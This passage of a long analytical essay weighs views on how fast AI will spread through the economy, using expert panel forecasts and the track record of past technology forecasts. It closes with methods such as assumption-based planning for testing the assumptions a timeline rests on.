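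*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that AI should be compared with smartphones and social media, which took off within years, and that surveys of adults miss businesses that run AI automatically inside their own systems. Its main objection is that slow adoption reflects how institutions work and tells us little about how different AI will eventually be. However, it finds Narayanan and Kapoor "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. A critic can therefore accept most of Narayanan and Kapoor's dates for adoption and still reject their conclusion that AI is normal.

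### The case that AI will remove its own obstacles

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also published "AI 2027", disputes the dates too. It predicts that within two to ten years, AI will begin to improve itself in a loop that ends with systems so capable that calculations about obstacles become irrelevant.

One premise is that many of the obstacles are themselves work that a capable enough system could do. Appel and colleagues found that complex uses of Claude depend on giving it the right background information, and that some firms may first need to reorganise their data, which is costly. An AI that could do any office job could reorganise the data, write the software that connects it to the firm's systems, and train the staff. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with a similar suggestion, that AI might speed its own spread by taking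 over the role skilled workers played in the past, when they figured out how to use new technologies in new settings.

A second premise is that the most important changes can come before AI is widely adopted. An AI company can use its systems in its own research before selling them to anyone. If 20,000 people at such companies handed over all their work to AI, the share of US work hours assisted by AI would rise by only about 0.01 percentage points, because the country has some 160 million workers. National surveys therefore couldn't detect the process that AI 2027 warns about most. METR's October 2026 study of research at Anthropic bears on it much more directly.

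Some people at AI companies expect AI to be able to improve itself soon. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60 percent chance that AI will be able to build better versions of itself by 2028.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that self-improvement wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because what limits powerful AI lies outside the system, where a better design can't overcome it. However quickly an AI redesigned itself, for example, it would still have to wait for courts to decide who is liable for its mistakes. They also doubt that a company could develop such systems in a laboratory at all. They think AI will have to learn many jobs by doing them, so it can improve only as fast as people put it to use. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of their essay, asks in its subtitle whether AGI can be developed "in an Ivory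 Tower".

If that premise is right, slow adoption delays capability as well as its effects. But the premise is weakest for AI research, where experiments run on computers and the company can observe the results directly. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the field was nowhere near self-improvement. METR's estimate makes that claim harder to defend, though a 1.7-fold acceleration is still far from AI improving itself without people. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement.

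### The case that capability is missing

A simpler explanation of slow adoption is that AI can't yet do most jobs. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that the debate depends on whether AI will keep improving until it can do everything people can. Some jobs will be left for people unless it does. He sees no reason for it to stop, because a company can pay people to record themselves doing whatever AI can't do and train the next system on the recordings.

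The AI researcher François Chollet, whom Thompson quotes, said that AI still couldn't work without supervision and couldn't fully perform any job that existed in 2022, "not even translator or customer support associate". On this view, unemployment below 5 percent and average economic growth in May 2026 reflected what AI could do at the time, so they don't show how long employers would hesitate to use more capable AI.

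Supervision could hold back adoption and then suddenly stop doing so, as an invented example shows. A task takes an employee an hour. AI does it instantly and almost for free, but the employee needs 15 minutes to check the result and another hour to redo the task if the result is wrong. The check catches every error. Without it, the company loses ten hours to each error.

| AI's success rate | Average cost with a check | Average cost without a check |
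|---|---|---|
| 80% | 27 minutes | 120 minutes |
| 95% | 18 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 99% | 16 minutes | 6 minutes |

Even at a success rate of 80 percent, AI cuts the time a task takes by more than half, so employees will use it and assisted hours will rise, but the company still needs employees to check the work. At about 97 percent, checking and not checking cost the company the same. Above that, it is better off not checking, and the task no longer needs an employee. A modest improvement in AI can therefore turn it from an assistant into a replacement, even if earlier adoption data gave no sign of the change.

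If an undetected error sets the company back 100 hours instead of ten, it should keep checking AI's work until AI succeeds 99.75 percent of the time. So high-stakes uses would come later, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, even if every institution acted immediately.

They could reply that someone has to test whether a system has reached a 99.75 percent success rate. A statistician needs about 1,200 successes in a row to say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.25 percent, and unusual cases may need their own tests. A system can therefore be capable for some time before anyone can safely rely on it.

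Claude usage provides some evidence that demand responds quickly to new abilities. Anthropic added web search in March 2025, and the share of conversations about searching databases and other sources had grown from 0.03 to 0.49 percent by August. Appel and colleagues also found that businesses used Claude most for tasks that cost relatively more to run, which suggests that price was not what limited their use. The rise in directive conversations could mean that Claude had become better at whole tasks, or that people had learned to trust it with them. Appel and colleagues point out that the first would put more workers at risk of replacement, while in the second case people who adapt well to AI could gain higher wages.

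However, capability can't explain every difference in adoption. People in Singapore use Claude 4.6 times as much as expected from the country's working-age population, and people in Nigeria 0.2 times as much, although both have the same models. Incomes and the kinds of work people do must account for most of that gap. Slow adoption in air traffic control is also hard to attribute to missing capability, since better technology has existed for decades.

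### What the two teams agree on

In July 2025, participants in a two-day workshop in Washington looked for predictions about the near future on which the "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" teams strongly disagreed. They found none, which surprised them. In November the two teams published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

They agree that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work together at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. Until then, people whose tasks AI takes over can probably switch to other tasks, and industries will hand over work gradually as they learn to trust it. They also agree that if companies build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the result will not be normal at all.

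According to the statement, strong AGI will probably not have arrived by the start of 2029, people will still do most jobs, and AI will not be able to discover new science independently. None of its authors would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029, because it might handle the average case well and still fail badly in rare ones. The AI 2027 team only narrowly agreed that strong AGI would not arrive by early 2029, since its members' median dates were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

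Within a year, Lifland and his colleagues had changed their position. Their November 2026 forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is hard to reconcile with the expectation that the world will still look much the same in early 2029. The expectation about science has also held up poorly, at least in mathematics, where AI has since solved several famous open problems.

In 2026, the group also published "AI 2040: Plan A", a plan for a different outcome. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China make a verified agreement to prevent runaway self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. The plan is a recommendation and doesn't replace the group's forecast. But even in this slower scenario, economic growth roughly doubles every year, which shows how little weight the group gives to the ordinary obstacles to diffusion.

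Narayanan and Kapoor have less reason to revise their view because of news about capability. Many people became more sympathetic to it after GPT-5 disappointed them, which Narayanan and Kapoor called strange. Their framework predicts slow effects even if AI advances quickly, so they think neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. This is consistent, but it means that almost the only way to test their view is with evidence about adoption, which takes years to collect. Self-improvement is the one development in AI itself that they say would count against it.

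### The expert panel's forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to replace claims of this kind with numerical forecasts that can be checked against events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. The experts answer a new survey every month, as do members of the public and a group of "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments.

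For most quantities, each panellist gives a median and the values they think the outcome has a 25 and a 75 percent chance of falling below. The panellists also explain their reasons. Because each expert gives a range, Murphy and colleagues can separate disagreement among the experts from each expert's own uncertainty, which a Delphi panel's quartile range cannot do. The two contributed about equally to the spread of the forecasts.

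The median expert expected generative AI to assist 18 percent of American work hours in 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10 percent. The typical expert gave a 75 percent chance that the share would be at least 9 percent. Experts also expected the share of American adults who use AI daily for companionship or emotional support to rise from 6 percent to 15 percent by 2030 and 30 percent by 2040. They expected driverless cars to provide a fifth of ride-hailing trips by 2030.

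The experts disagreed much more about medicine. A quarter of them expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved drugs in 2040, and another quarter expected less than 10 percent. Forecasts differed little by profession on any topic, including between computer scientists and economists, so the dispute over diffusion isn't simply between people who know the technology and people who know the economy.

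The forecast for work hours has a flawed starting point. The survey gave panellists a current share of 2 percent, but Bick and his co-authors later revised their method, which raised the estimate for late 2024 to 4.1 percent. The forecast of 18 percent is nine times the first figure and about four times the second. Seeing the revised figure would have raised the answers of panellists who thought in multiples, but not of those who pictured a typical working day in 2030.

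So far the forecast looks reasonable. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a prediction market page, gives the experts' median forecasts as 4 percent for 2025 and 8 percent for 2027. The survey result for the second quarter of 2026, 6.3 percent, lies between them. The share has grown by about a third a year since late 2024, and at that rate it would reach 18 percent in early 2030. If it instead rises by the same number of percentage points each year, it will be near 13 percent at the end of 2030. It isn't yet possible to tell from the data which of these paths the share is following.

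The same panel's forecasts of AI capability were much too cautious. In 2025, the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. In November 2026, AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. In the spring of 2026, the median expert expected the longest task that AI could complete with 80 percent reliability on METR's tests to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

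Narayanan and Kapoor would predict that AI capability would run ahead of forecasts while adoption matched them. The same pattern would also appear if employers were waiting for AI to become reliable enough, so it can't be used to tell whether the cause is slow diffusion or missing capability.

The panel raised its expectations slightly in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a second round of a question about AI's importance by 2040, rated on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI would rank with electricity as a technology of the century, a 35 percent chance that it would rank higher, and a 30 percent chance that it would rank lower. Among experts who answered both times, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06, where 8 is the level of electricity.

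The update's headline date for AGI, a median of 2050, is conditional on most of the expert panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a commercial system had to outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts' median estimate of the chance of such agreement was 80 percent, so the unconditional chance by 2050 is 40 percent, or half of 80 percent. The panel's 75 percent date was 2065, which gives a 60 percent chance by then and puts the unconditional median in the late 2050s.

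### Observations that would separate the views

| Observation | Slow diffusion | AI removes obstacles | Missing capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use grows every year while AI still needs supervision | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| AI makes an AI company's research many times faster | Unexpected | Expected | Possible |
| AI can do a whole job alone, but employers take ten years to hand it over | Expected | Unexpected | Unexpected |
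| Employers hand over a job within two years of AI being able to do it | Unexpected | Expected | Expected |
| AI shortens waits for data, permits or trials without any change in the law | Unexpected | Expected | Possible |

Most statistics that people quote in this debate belong in the first row. Another 200 million users, or a survey in which AI assists 9 percent of work hours, would fit all three views. Several more years of low unemployment would also fit them, since even AI 2027 predicts that AI will behave like a normal technology until it approaches strong AGI.

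The rows about whole jobs are more useful, but only if someone measures what AI can do separately from what employers let it do. Otherwise, anyone who thinks AI still lacks some necessary capability can blame any delay on that. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early warning system that would report when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. The number of years between such a report and a change in employment would measure the delay caused by institutions.

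Comparing places with different rules is another way to test what slows adoption. American and European hospitals can buy much the same software, but Europe lets ChestLink report on healthy chest X-rays without a radiologist. If hospitals in both places kept using a radiologist for every image, doubts about the software would be the likelier explanation, but if they stopped quickly only where the rules allow it, that would point to law and liability.

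The row about AI companies may be settled first. If Lifland and his colleagues are right about 2027, research at one or more companies will speed up by far more than METR's 1.7-fold estimate within about a year. The panel expects AI to assist only 8 percent of American work hours at that point.

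## How past timelines fared

Most of the AI panel's forecasts are for dates that have not yet arrived. But forecasters in the 1960s made similar lists for the year 2000, and enough time has passed to see which predictions came true.

### One hundred innovations by 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned forecaster, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed one hundred technical innovations they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Albright (2002) tested the list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*. Eight experts from industry and universities separately rated each item from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good prediction that had come true, 3 "not yet", 4 wrong, and 5 that the judge wondered what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted an item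 as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that about 45 percent of the items met this standard.

Under this rule, one judge could make an item fail even if the other seven thought it had come true. Seven scores of 2 and one of 3, for example, gave a failing average of 2.125. A majority vote might have produced a higher figure.

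The best-rated items were cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts to homes, and the many uses of lasers. The worst-rated included human hibernation and digging mines with nuclear explosives. Albright grouped the items into nine fields. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were accurate, but in every other field, including health and biotechnology, the share was about 50 percent or lower.

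Albright's explanation is that computers and communication equipment were already becoming steadily more capable and cheaper in 1967, and this continued. Human hibernation had no such trend to extend. A less flattering explanation is that some of the computing predictions were easy. Many large companies already used computers in 1967, so predicting that most businesses would use them took less foresight than predicting a technology that did not exist.

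*Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, a study of forecasts that military technologists made in the 1990s for 2020, found a similar pattern. It reports that forecasts of "informational" technologies were significantly more accurate than forecasts of "physical" ones, with an average accuracy of 0.76 overall. That score is not comparable with Albright's 45 percent because the two studies measured different things. The military study also reports that 89 percent of the forecasts named research directions that had materialised or still looked promising, but this figure can include technologies that never work.

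Whether 45 percent is a poor result depends on what Kahn and Wiener expected. They wrote that for each item one could find a responsible opinion that it would very likely arrive before 2000, and that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser takes this to mean they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred items to come true. That would make them far more overconfident than untrained people in studies of general knowledge questions, who are usually right 70 to 80 percent of the time when they say they are 90 percent sure.

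He has some doubts about this reading, because many of the items are so radical that it is hard to imagine anyone being nearly certain of them. Perhaps Kahn and Wiener meant only that 90 to 95 of the items had a "great likelihood", which might mean anything from 65 to 90 percent. In that case they should have expected about 59 to 86 of the items to come true, even if none of the others did, and the actual number was still lower.

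Muehlhauser prefers the stronger reading because of the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" possibilities. Kahn and Wiener described these as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means chances between 17 and 83 percent. If every item on the main list was likelier than every item on this one, each main-list item must have had a chance above 83 percent. But the two lists may have overlapped, so this argument isn't decisive. Kahn and Wiener also denied that the book was an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, which is hard to reconcile with calling a hundred innovations very likely.

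### AI and biology in the 1964 study

The RAND study of 1964 gives little support for the idea, which Albright's results might suggest, that early forecasts about AI did better than those about biology. In the study, panels of experts estimated when future events would happen, over several rounds of questionnaires. The table shows six of its items, chosen for their subjects and not as a fair sample.

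| Event | Median date | What happened | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated language translators | 1972 | Crude systems existed by about 1970, fluent ones in the 2010s | Capability |
| Automation of office work and services displaces a quarter of the work force | Between 1974 and 1979 | Office employment went on growing | Capability and adoption |
| A machine scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | A chatbot did so on verbal questions in 2023 | Capability |
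| General immunization against bacterial and viral diseases | 1994 | Each vaccine still protects against one or a few diseases | Capability |
| Correction of some hereditary defects by changing genes | 2000 | The first clear success came in 2000 | None; the item did not cover adoption |
| Chemical control of ageing adds 50 years to life | Between 2020 and 2100 | Nobody can do this yet | Too early to score |

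Translation shows how much the wording of a forecast matters. The US Air Force was using a computer to translate Russian by 1970, so a generous judge could call the 1972 date correct. But the automation panel also expected automatic translation with correct grammar by 1979 at the latest. Software did not produce reliably fluent translations between major languages until the second half of the 2010s. By then hundreds of millions of people were already using free translation services, so adoption caused almost none of the delay.

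The item about IQ tests is defined much more clearly. Gordon and Helmer required the machine to answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. In 2023, 33 years after the median date, a psychologist gave ChatGPT the verbal part of a standard test and estimated its verbal IQ at 155. ChatGPT could not yet take the parts with pictures.

A late arrival does not by itself make a median date wrong, since about half of all events should come later than a well-judged median. But the panellists also named the year by which they were 90 percent confident that an event would have happened. For events expected by 2000, this year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the median. Applying that ratio to the IQ item gives

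1964 + 1.8 × 26 ≈ 2011,

and the same calculation for general immunization gives 2018. Both dates passed without the event. Allowing for uncertainty in the way the panellists themselves did would therefore not have saved either forecast.

The RAND panel gave an even chance that general immunization against bacteria and viruses would be available by 1994. The forecast failed because no single biochemical treatment can provide such broad protection. Even if one had been developed, adoption would probably have caused further delay. American doctors have had a measles vaccine since 1963, yet measles still killed about 100,000 people worldwide in 2023, most of them unvaccinated children. Time's 1960s essay *The Futurists* reported that nearly all experts expected bacterial and viral diseases to be "virtually wiped out" by 2000. This was a much more confident prediction than the panel's, and it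 concerned the effect of immunization rather than its availability.

The date forecast for the ageing item has not yet arrived. Life expectancy in the United States has risen from about 70 years in 1964 to about 79, but mainly because fewer people die early, so the rise does not show that anyone can slow ageing itself.

Most of the errors in the table concern capability. AI forecasters could not use the falling price of computers to estimate how far they were from a machine that understood English, because nobody had a way to measure that distance. The trends that made forecasts of communication accurate were therefore of little use to them.

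### Francis Collins on genomic medicine

Francis Collins, who led the Human Genome Project, made some of the best-known medical predictions with specific dates. In 2001 he and the geneticist Victor McKusick described in the medical journal *JAMA* what they expected genetics to do for patients by 2010 and 2020.

One forecast was that by 2010 people would be able to take predictive genetic tests for as many as a dozen common conditions and act to reduce their risks. Companies were selling such tests by then, so the forecast was right about availability, but the tests predicted little. In a study of about 19,000 American women published that year, a score based on 101 genetic variants did not improve predictions of heart disease once researchers took the usual risk factors into account.

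The predictions for 2020 fared differently from one another:

| Prediction for 2020 | Situation in 2020 | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors determine the molecular fingerprint of every tumour and choose treatment to match | Common for some cancers, such as lung cancer, but far from universal | Capability and adoption |
| Doctors routinely use genetic tests to predict how patients will respond to many drugs | Useful tests existed for dozens of drugs, but most doctors did not order them | Mostly adoption |
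| Gene-based "designer drugs" for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness are on the market | Very few existed | Capability |

The designer drugs failed to appear largely because hundreds or thousands of genetic variants contribute to a disease such as type 2 diabetes. Most have a tiny effect, so finding them rarely gives a company an obvious drug target. Genetic research did lead to new drugs for high cholesterol. In 2003 researchers linked rare mutations in a gene called PCSK9 to very high cholesterol, and regulators approved the first drugs that block the gene's protein in 2015.

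Genome sequencing had the kind of trend that Albright recommends looking for. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to little more than $1,000 by the end of 2015, faster than the cost of computing. A forecaster who extended this trend could have predicted cheap sequencing fairly well, but could not have used it to predict how much doctors would learn from the sequences, or how long it would take to turn that knowledge into drugs. In 2010 Francis Collins acknowledged in *Nature* that the consequences for clinical medicine had so far been modest.

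### Forecasts that were too slow

Past forecasters sometimes underestimated the pace of change. The 1964 study forecast a world population of 5.1 billion in 2000 and about 8 billion in 2100. The actual population was about 6.1 billion in 2000 and passed 8 billion in 2022. Gordon and Helmer noted that their panel expected much slower growth than simply extrapolating past growth would have suggested. The panellists saw the acceptance of birth control as the least predictable factor.

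A more recent example comes from mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven difficult problems and offered $1 million for the first correct solution to each (Fortune, 2026). By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In August and September of that year, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its panel of experts how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" another. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the answers of 277 experts.

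| Deadline | Median answer | Lowest quarter of experts | Highest quarter of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% | 10% or less | 50% or more |
| 2040 | 60% | 30% or less | 81% or more |

Experts with low forecasts often argued that these problems required deep new concepts that current AI could not produce. They also noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. Experts with high forecasts pointed to AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and to a January 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that his company was close to solving one of the problems within a year or a year and a half.

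In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the day after the announcement that the steps were valid.

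The wording of the question complicates the scoring because a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, according to FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians, and a wait of at least two years after publication. For the one problem solved before 2026, recognition came seven years after publication. The panel had also given a 10 percent chance for 2027, and that question will almost certainly resolve as "no", even though AI had helped to solve two of the problems by the end of 2026. The 2030 question could resolve either way if the Clay Institute is slow.

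The two-year rule therefore justifies low answers for 2027 and, to some extent, for 2030, but not for 2040, since a forecaster could allow several years for recognition and still leave more than a decade for a solution. The condition that AI must have "substantially assisted" should not cause much trouble either. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses how much Alpöge himself mattered to the result.

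A single success can't prove that a 30 percent forecast was unreasonable, but forecasters can still compare answers by how badly they missed. One common method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens. Assuming that the Clay Institute recognises one of the solutions by 2040, the penalties are

- 0.49 for a forecast of 30 percent,
- 0.16 for a forecast of 60 percent,
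- 0.04 for a forecast of 81 percent.

Someone who knew nothing and answered 50 percent to every question would score 0.25, so the worst-performing quarter of the experts presumably did worse than that.

Their argument from history also allowed for a higher figure than they gave. If people solve one such problem every 25 years on average, the chance of at least one more solution in the next 15 years is 1 − exp(−15/25), or about 45 percent. A forecast of 30 percent is therefore compatible with AI taking part in most of the solutions without speeding them up. This calculation is very rough because it is based on a single past success, but it shows how little acceleration the low forecasts assumed.

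Dan Mayland, a superforecaster whom FRI interviewed, gave 2 percent for 2027, 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040. His 2027 figure was low because he had read the rules closely and noticed that a success that year would need a solution published by the end of 2025. The statement from Google DeepMind influenced his other answers most. Its timing was nearly right, although a different company released the solution.

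Other forecasts also expected AI to progress slowly in mathematics. The Metaculus question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which is about the Millennium Prize problems, had a median forecast of December 2035 in June 2026. Only 17 people had answered, and the criteria were stricter, requiring a peer-reviewed proof by an AI working alone. A proof that Alpöge found with Claude may not qualify. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, the mathematician Daniel Litt explains how he came to concede a bet that AI could not write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal. He made the bet after complaining about inflated predictions in March 2025 and conceded within a year and a half.

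Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated recent AI progress even more than AI experts had, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

A forecaster can't correct for all this by adding a standard delay. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. The proof usually cited as the first to do this came in 1996, almost three decades late. But a forecaster who then added thirty years to every claim about AI and mathematics would have been badly wrong in 2026.

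### The limits of scoring

Vague predictions are the most common obstacle to scoring old forecasts fairly. In 1957 Simon said that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", and Open Philanthropy notes that he gave no explicit timeline. The 1964 panel gave a date of 1983 for widespread use of drugs that change particular personality traits. Doctors in the United States began prescribing Prozac a few years after that date. It treats depression, but some patients said it changed their personality, so a judge could count the forecast as nearly right or as wrong. Albright's judges disagreed most about forecasts like this one, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

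Exact years can also suggest more precision than the forecaster intended. *Hindsight to foresight* (Barbosa, Lyra and colleagues, 2024) collected 214 dated events from articles in a journal of futures research. Round years made up 76 percent of the dates, with 51 events in 2030 and 44 in 2050. If the dates were spread evenly, only about 20 percent would be multiples of five. A forecaster who writes "2030" may mean "in about ten years", so it would be unfair to mark the forecast wrong because the event happened in 2032.

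A forecaster's score also means little without a baseline, because some predictions are easier than others. The 1964 panel gave 1970 as the median date for effective birth control by a pill or other cheap and simple means, but the US had already approved the contraceptive pill in 1960. Muehlhauser would have liked to compare Kahn and Wiener's forecasts with a poll of other experts from the same year. To use invented numbers, suppose such a poll had given the items on one forecaster's list an average chance of 80 percent and the items on another's 20 percent. If 80 percent of the first list and 45 percent of the second came true, the first forecaster would have the better score, but the second would have known more than the other experts did.

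People also tend to remember the predictions that came true. In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman (2020) reviewed the 1964 study for RAND and wrote that many of its predictions had come true, including artificial organs, oral contraception and automated translation. She did not compare them with the predicted dates, so she counted translation as a success although fluent software came decades late. Ignoring the dates also made some forecasts look worse than they were. Bauman counted control of gravity as a clear miss and attributed it to one panellist, but the whole panel had dated it. Their median was 2063, and at least a quarter of them said "never".

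Forecasters who score themselves have an even stronger reason to be generous. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has claimed that 86 percent of his predictions were correct. He counted 115 of 147 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two. Without those 12, the share is 78 percent. Self-scored results are not always flattering, however. In *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling asked contributors to a 1969 Delphi study to review their predictions years later. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many of the contributors had lost faith in the whole project.

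A forecast can also change the outcome it describes. Gordon and Helmer worked out what a forecaster should do in that case. Let f(x) be the chance that an event happens after someone has announced its probability as x. A forecast is consistent if

f(x) = x.

Suppose a new technology has a 60 percent chance of causing a serious accident if nobody forecasts one, and each ten points of announced probability lower that chance by five points because people take more care. If x is the announced probability, the real chance is f(x) = 0.6 − 0.5x. A forecaster who announces 60 percent will be wrong, because the announcement lowers the chance to 30 percent. The consistent forecast is 40 percent, because announcing it makes the chance exactly 40 percent. If no accident happens, nobody can tell from the outcome whether the forecaster exaggerated the danger or the warning worked.

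A pessimistic forecast can help cause the slow progress it predicts. In 1966 a committee advising the US government reported that useful machine translation was not in sight, and American funding for research on it fell sharply. Progress over the following years was slow, as the committee had forecast, but this was partly because of the lost funding. Progress might have been slow anyway, since the methods that eventually worked needed far more text and computing power than anyone had in the 1960s.

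## How to find the assumptions a timeline depends on

Francis Collins's forecast of gene-based "designer drugs" for diabetes and high blood pressure by 2020 depended on the assumption that a few genes with large effects would explain much of each disease. By about 2010, studies of thousands of patients were showing that this was wrong. Anyone who knew the forecast depended on that assumption could have revised the date a decade before it passed. Finding such assumptions takes some method, because forecasters usually state only a few of them.

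### Assumption-Based Planning

The best-known method comes from RAND, which developed it for the US Army from the late 1980s. The Army wanted to know how it might have to fight up to 30 years later, and had been extending current trends into a single most likely future. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) instead proposes starting from an existing plan and looking for ways it could fail. The method has five steps and works in much the same way for a timeline.

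Planners begin by listing the plan's assumptions, which are the assertions about the future that it depends on. Some are stated in the documents. To find others, planners take each choice in the plan and ask what would have to be true for it to make sense. Dewar and colleagues read the Army's draft doctrine, interviewed the people who wrote it, and agreed with them on a list of 23 assumptions. Eight were unstated, including that the United States would at least match any enemy in long-range weapons.

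The next step is to find the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan would have to change significantly without it. The term comes from Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*. An assumption can be important without being load-bearing. The Army had spent a lot of money preparing to fight alongside allies, for example, but its doctrine would have stayed the same if it had fought alone. The doctrine would have needed major changes if the Army's long-range weapons had stopped working against a well-equipped enemy.

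An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false within the planning period. To find such events, Dewar and colleagues asked 16 experts to imagine waking up after 30 years asleep and working out the Army's current purpose by asking ten yes-or-no questions about the world. One question was whether the United States still acted as the world's policeman. The experts had reason to ask only about things that could have changed, so their questions revealed what they thought might change. If the list of vulnerable assumptions gets too long, planners can rank them by importance multiplied by probability of failure. But Dewar and colleagues advise against cutting many, since planners might once have dismissed the disappearance of the Soviet threat in Europe as too unlikely.

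For each remaining assumption, planners choose signposts, which are events that would show whether it is holding or failing. Signposts have to be clear, and clear ones are often hard to find. For example, if the United Nations stops one war, or even three of the next four, that doesn't prove it has replaced the United States as the world's policeman. The oil company Shell had more success in the 1980s, when it was considering an expensive gas platform in the North Sea. The platform would be profitable only if European countries kept limiting their purchases of Soviet gas. Shell's planners worked out what kind of Soviet leader might end the hostility behind that limit, and named Mikhail Gorbachev as a candidate before he took power. This example comes from a book by the scenario planner Peter Schwartz, and it may not be typical, because planners rarely write books about signposts that misled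 them.

The last two steps are to plan shaping actions and hedging actions. A shaping action is meant to keep an assumption true, and a hedging action prepares for its failure. In Dewar's example of someone driving to a dinner date in an unreliable car, repairing the car is a shaping action and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedging action. A health ministry that expects a new drug in 2037 could pay for more trial sites to keep the date realistic, and keep training staff in the existing treatment in case the drug is delayed.

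### Whether such methods improve judgment

Intelligence analysts use a shorter procedure called the key assumptions check, one of twelve techniques in *A Tradecraft Primer*, a CIA training guide. As *Key Assumptions Check* summarises it, analysts write down their current conclusion, list every stated and unstated premise that must be true for it to hold, challenge each one, and keep only those the conclusion needs. The guide's example is the 2002 sniper attacks in the Washington area. Police looked for a white van and, according to many press profiles, a lone white man, but the killers were two black men in a blue car.

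The check covers roughly the first two steps of Assumption-Based Planning. It suits a forecaster who wants to know whether a date is sound but has no plan to protect. However, the sniper case was chosen with hindsight and shows only that a check could have helped.

Better evidence is scarce. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) found that American agencies did not routinely measure whether such techniques improved their analysis. The few earlier experiments tested related techniques and had mixed results. Structured hypothesis testing made analysts markedly more accurate in one of two experiments published in 2000, and had little effect in the other. In a 2004 experiment, a method of comparing rival hypotheses made participants less likely to favour evidence for what they already believed, but only if they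 had never worked in intelligence. Other studies found that appointing a devil's advocate sometimes made a group more confident in its original view. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) still criticised agencies for recommending these methods without rigorous tests.

Artner and colleagues also read 29 CIA assessments from two weeks in July 2014. Only six explicitly used a structured technique, and one of those was built around a check of four key assumptions. The six generally considered a wider range of outcomes than the rest, many of which simply extrapolated current trends. But the researchers knew which assessments had used the techniques, and they did not score any of the predictions for accuracy.

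Dewar also acknowledges that the method's benefits are hard to measure. In late 2000 he pointed out to a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume an endless economic boom, which surprised its head of planning. The market fell before the company had finished thinking about a downturn. The method had found a real weakness, but nobody can say how much better the company did as a result. Dewar and colleagues note that a proper test would need a competing plan running in parallel. So far, there is reasonable evidence that checking assumptions makes people consider more possibilities, but very little that it makes their dates more accurate.

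### Changing one assumption at a time

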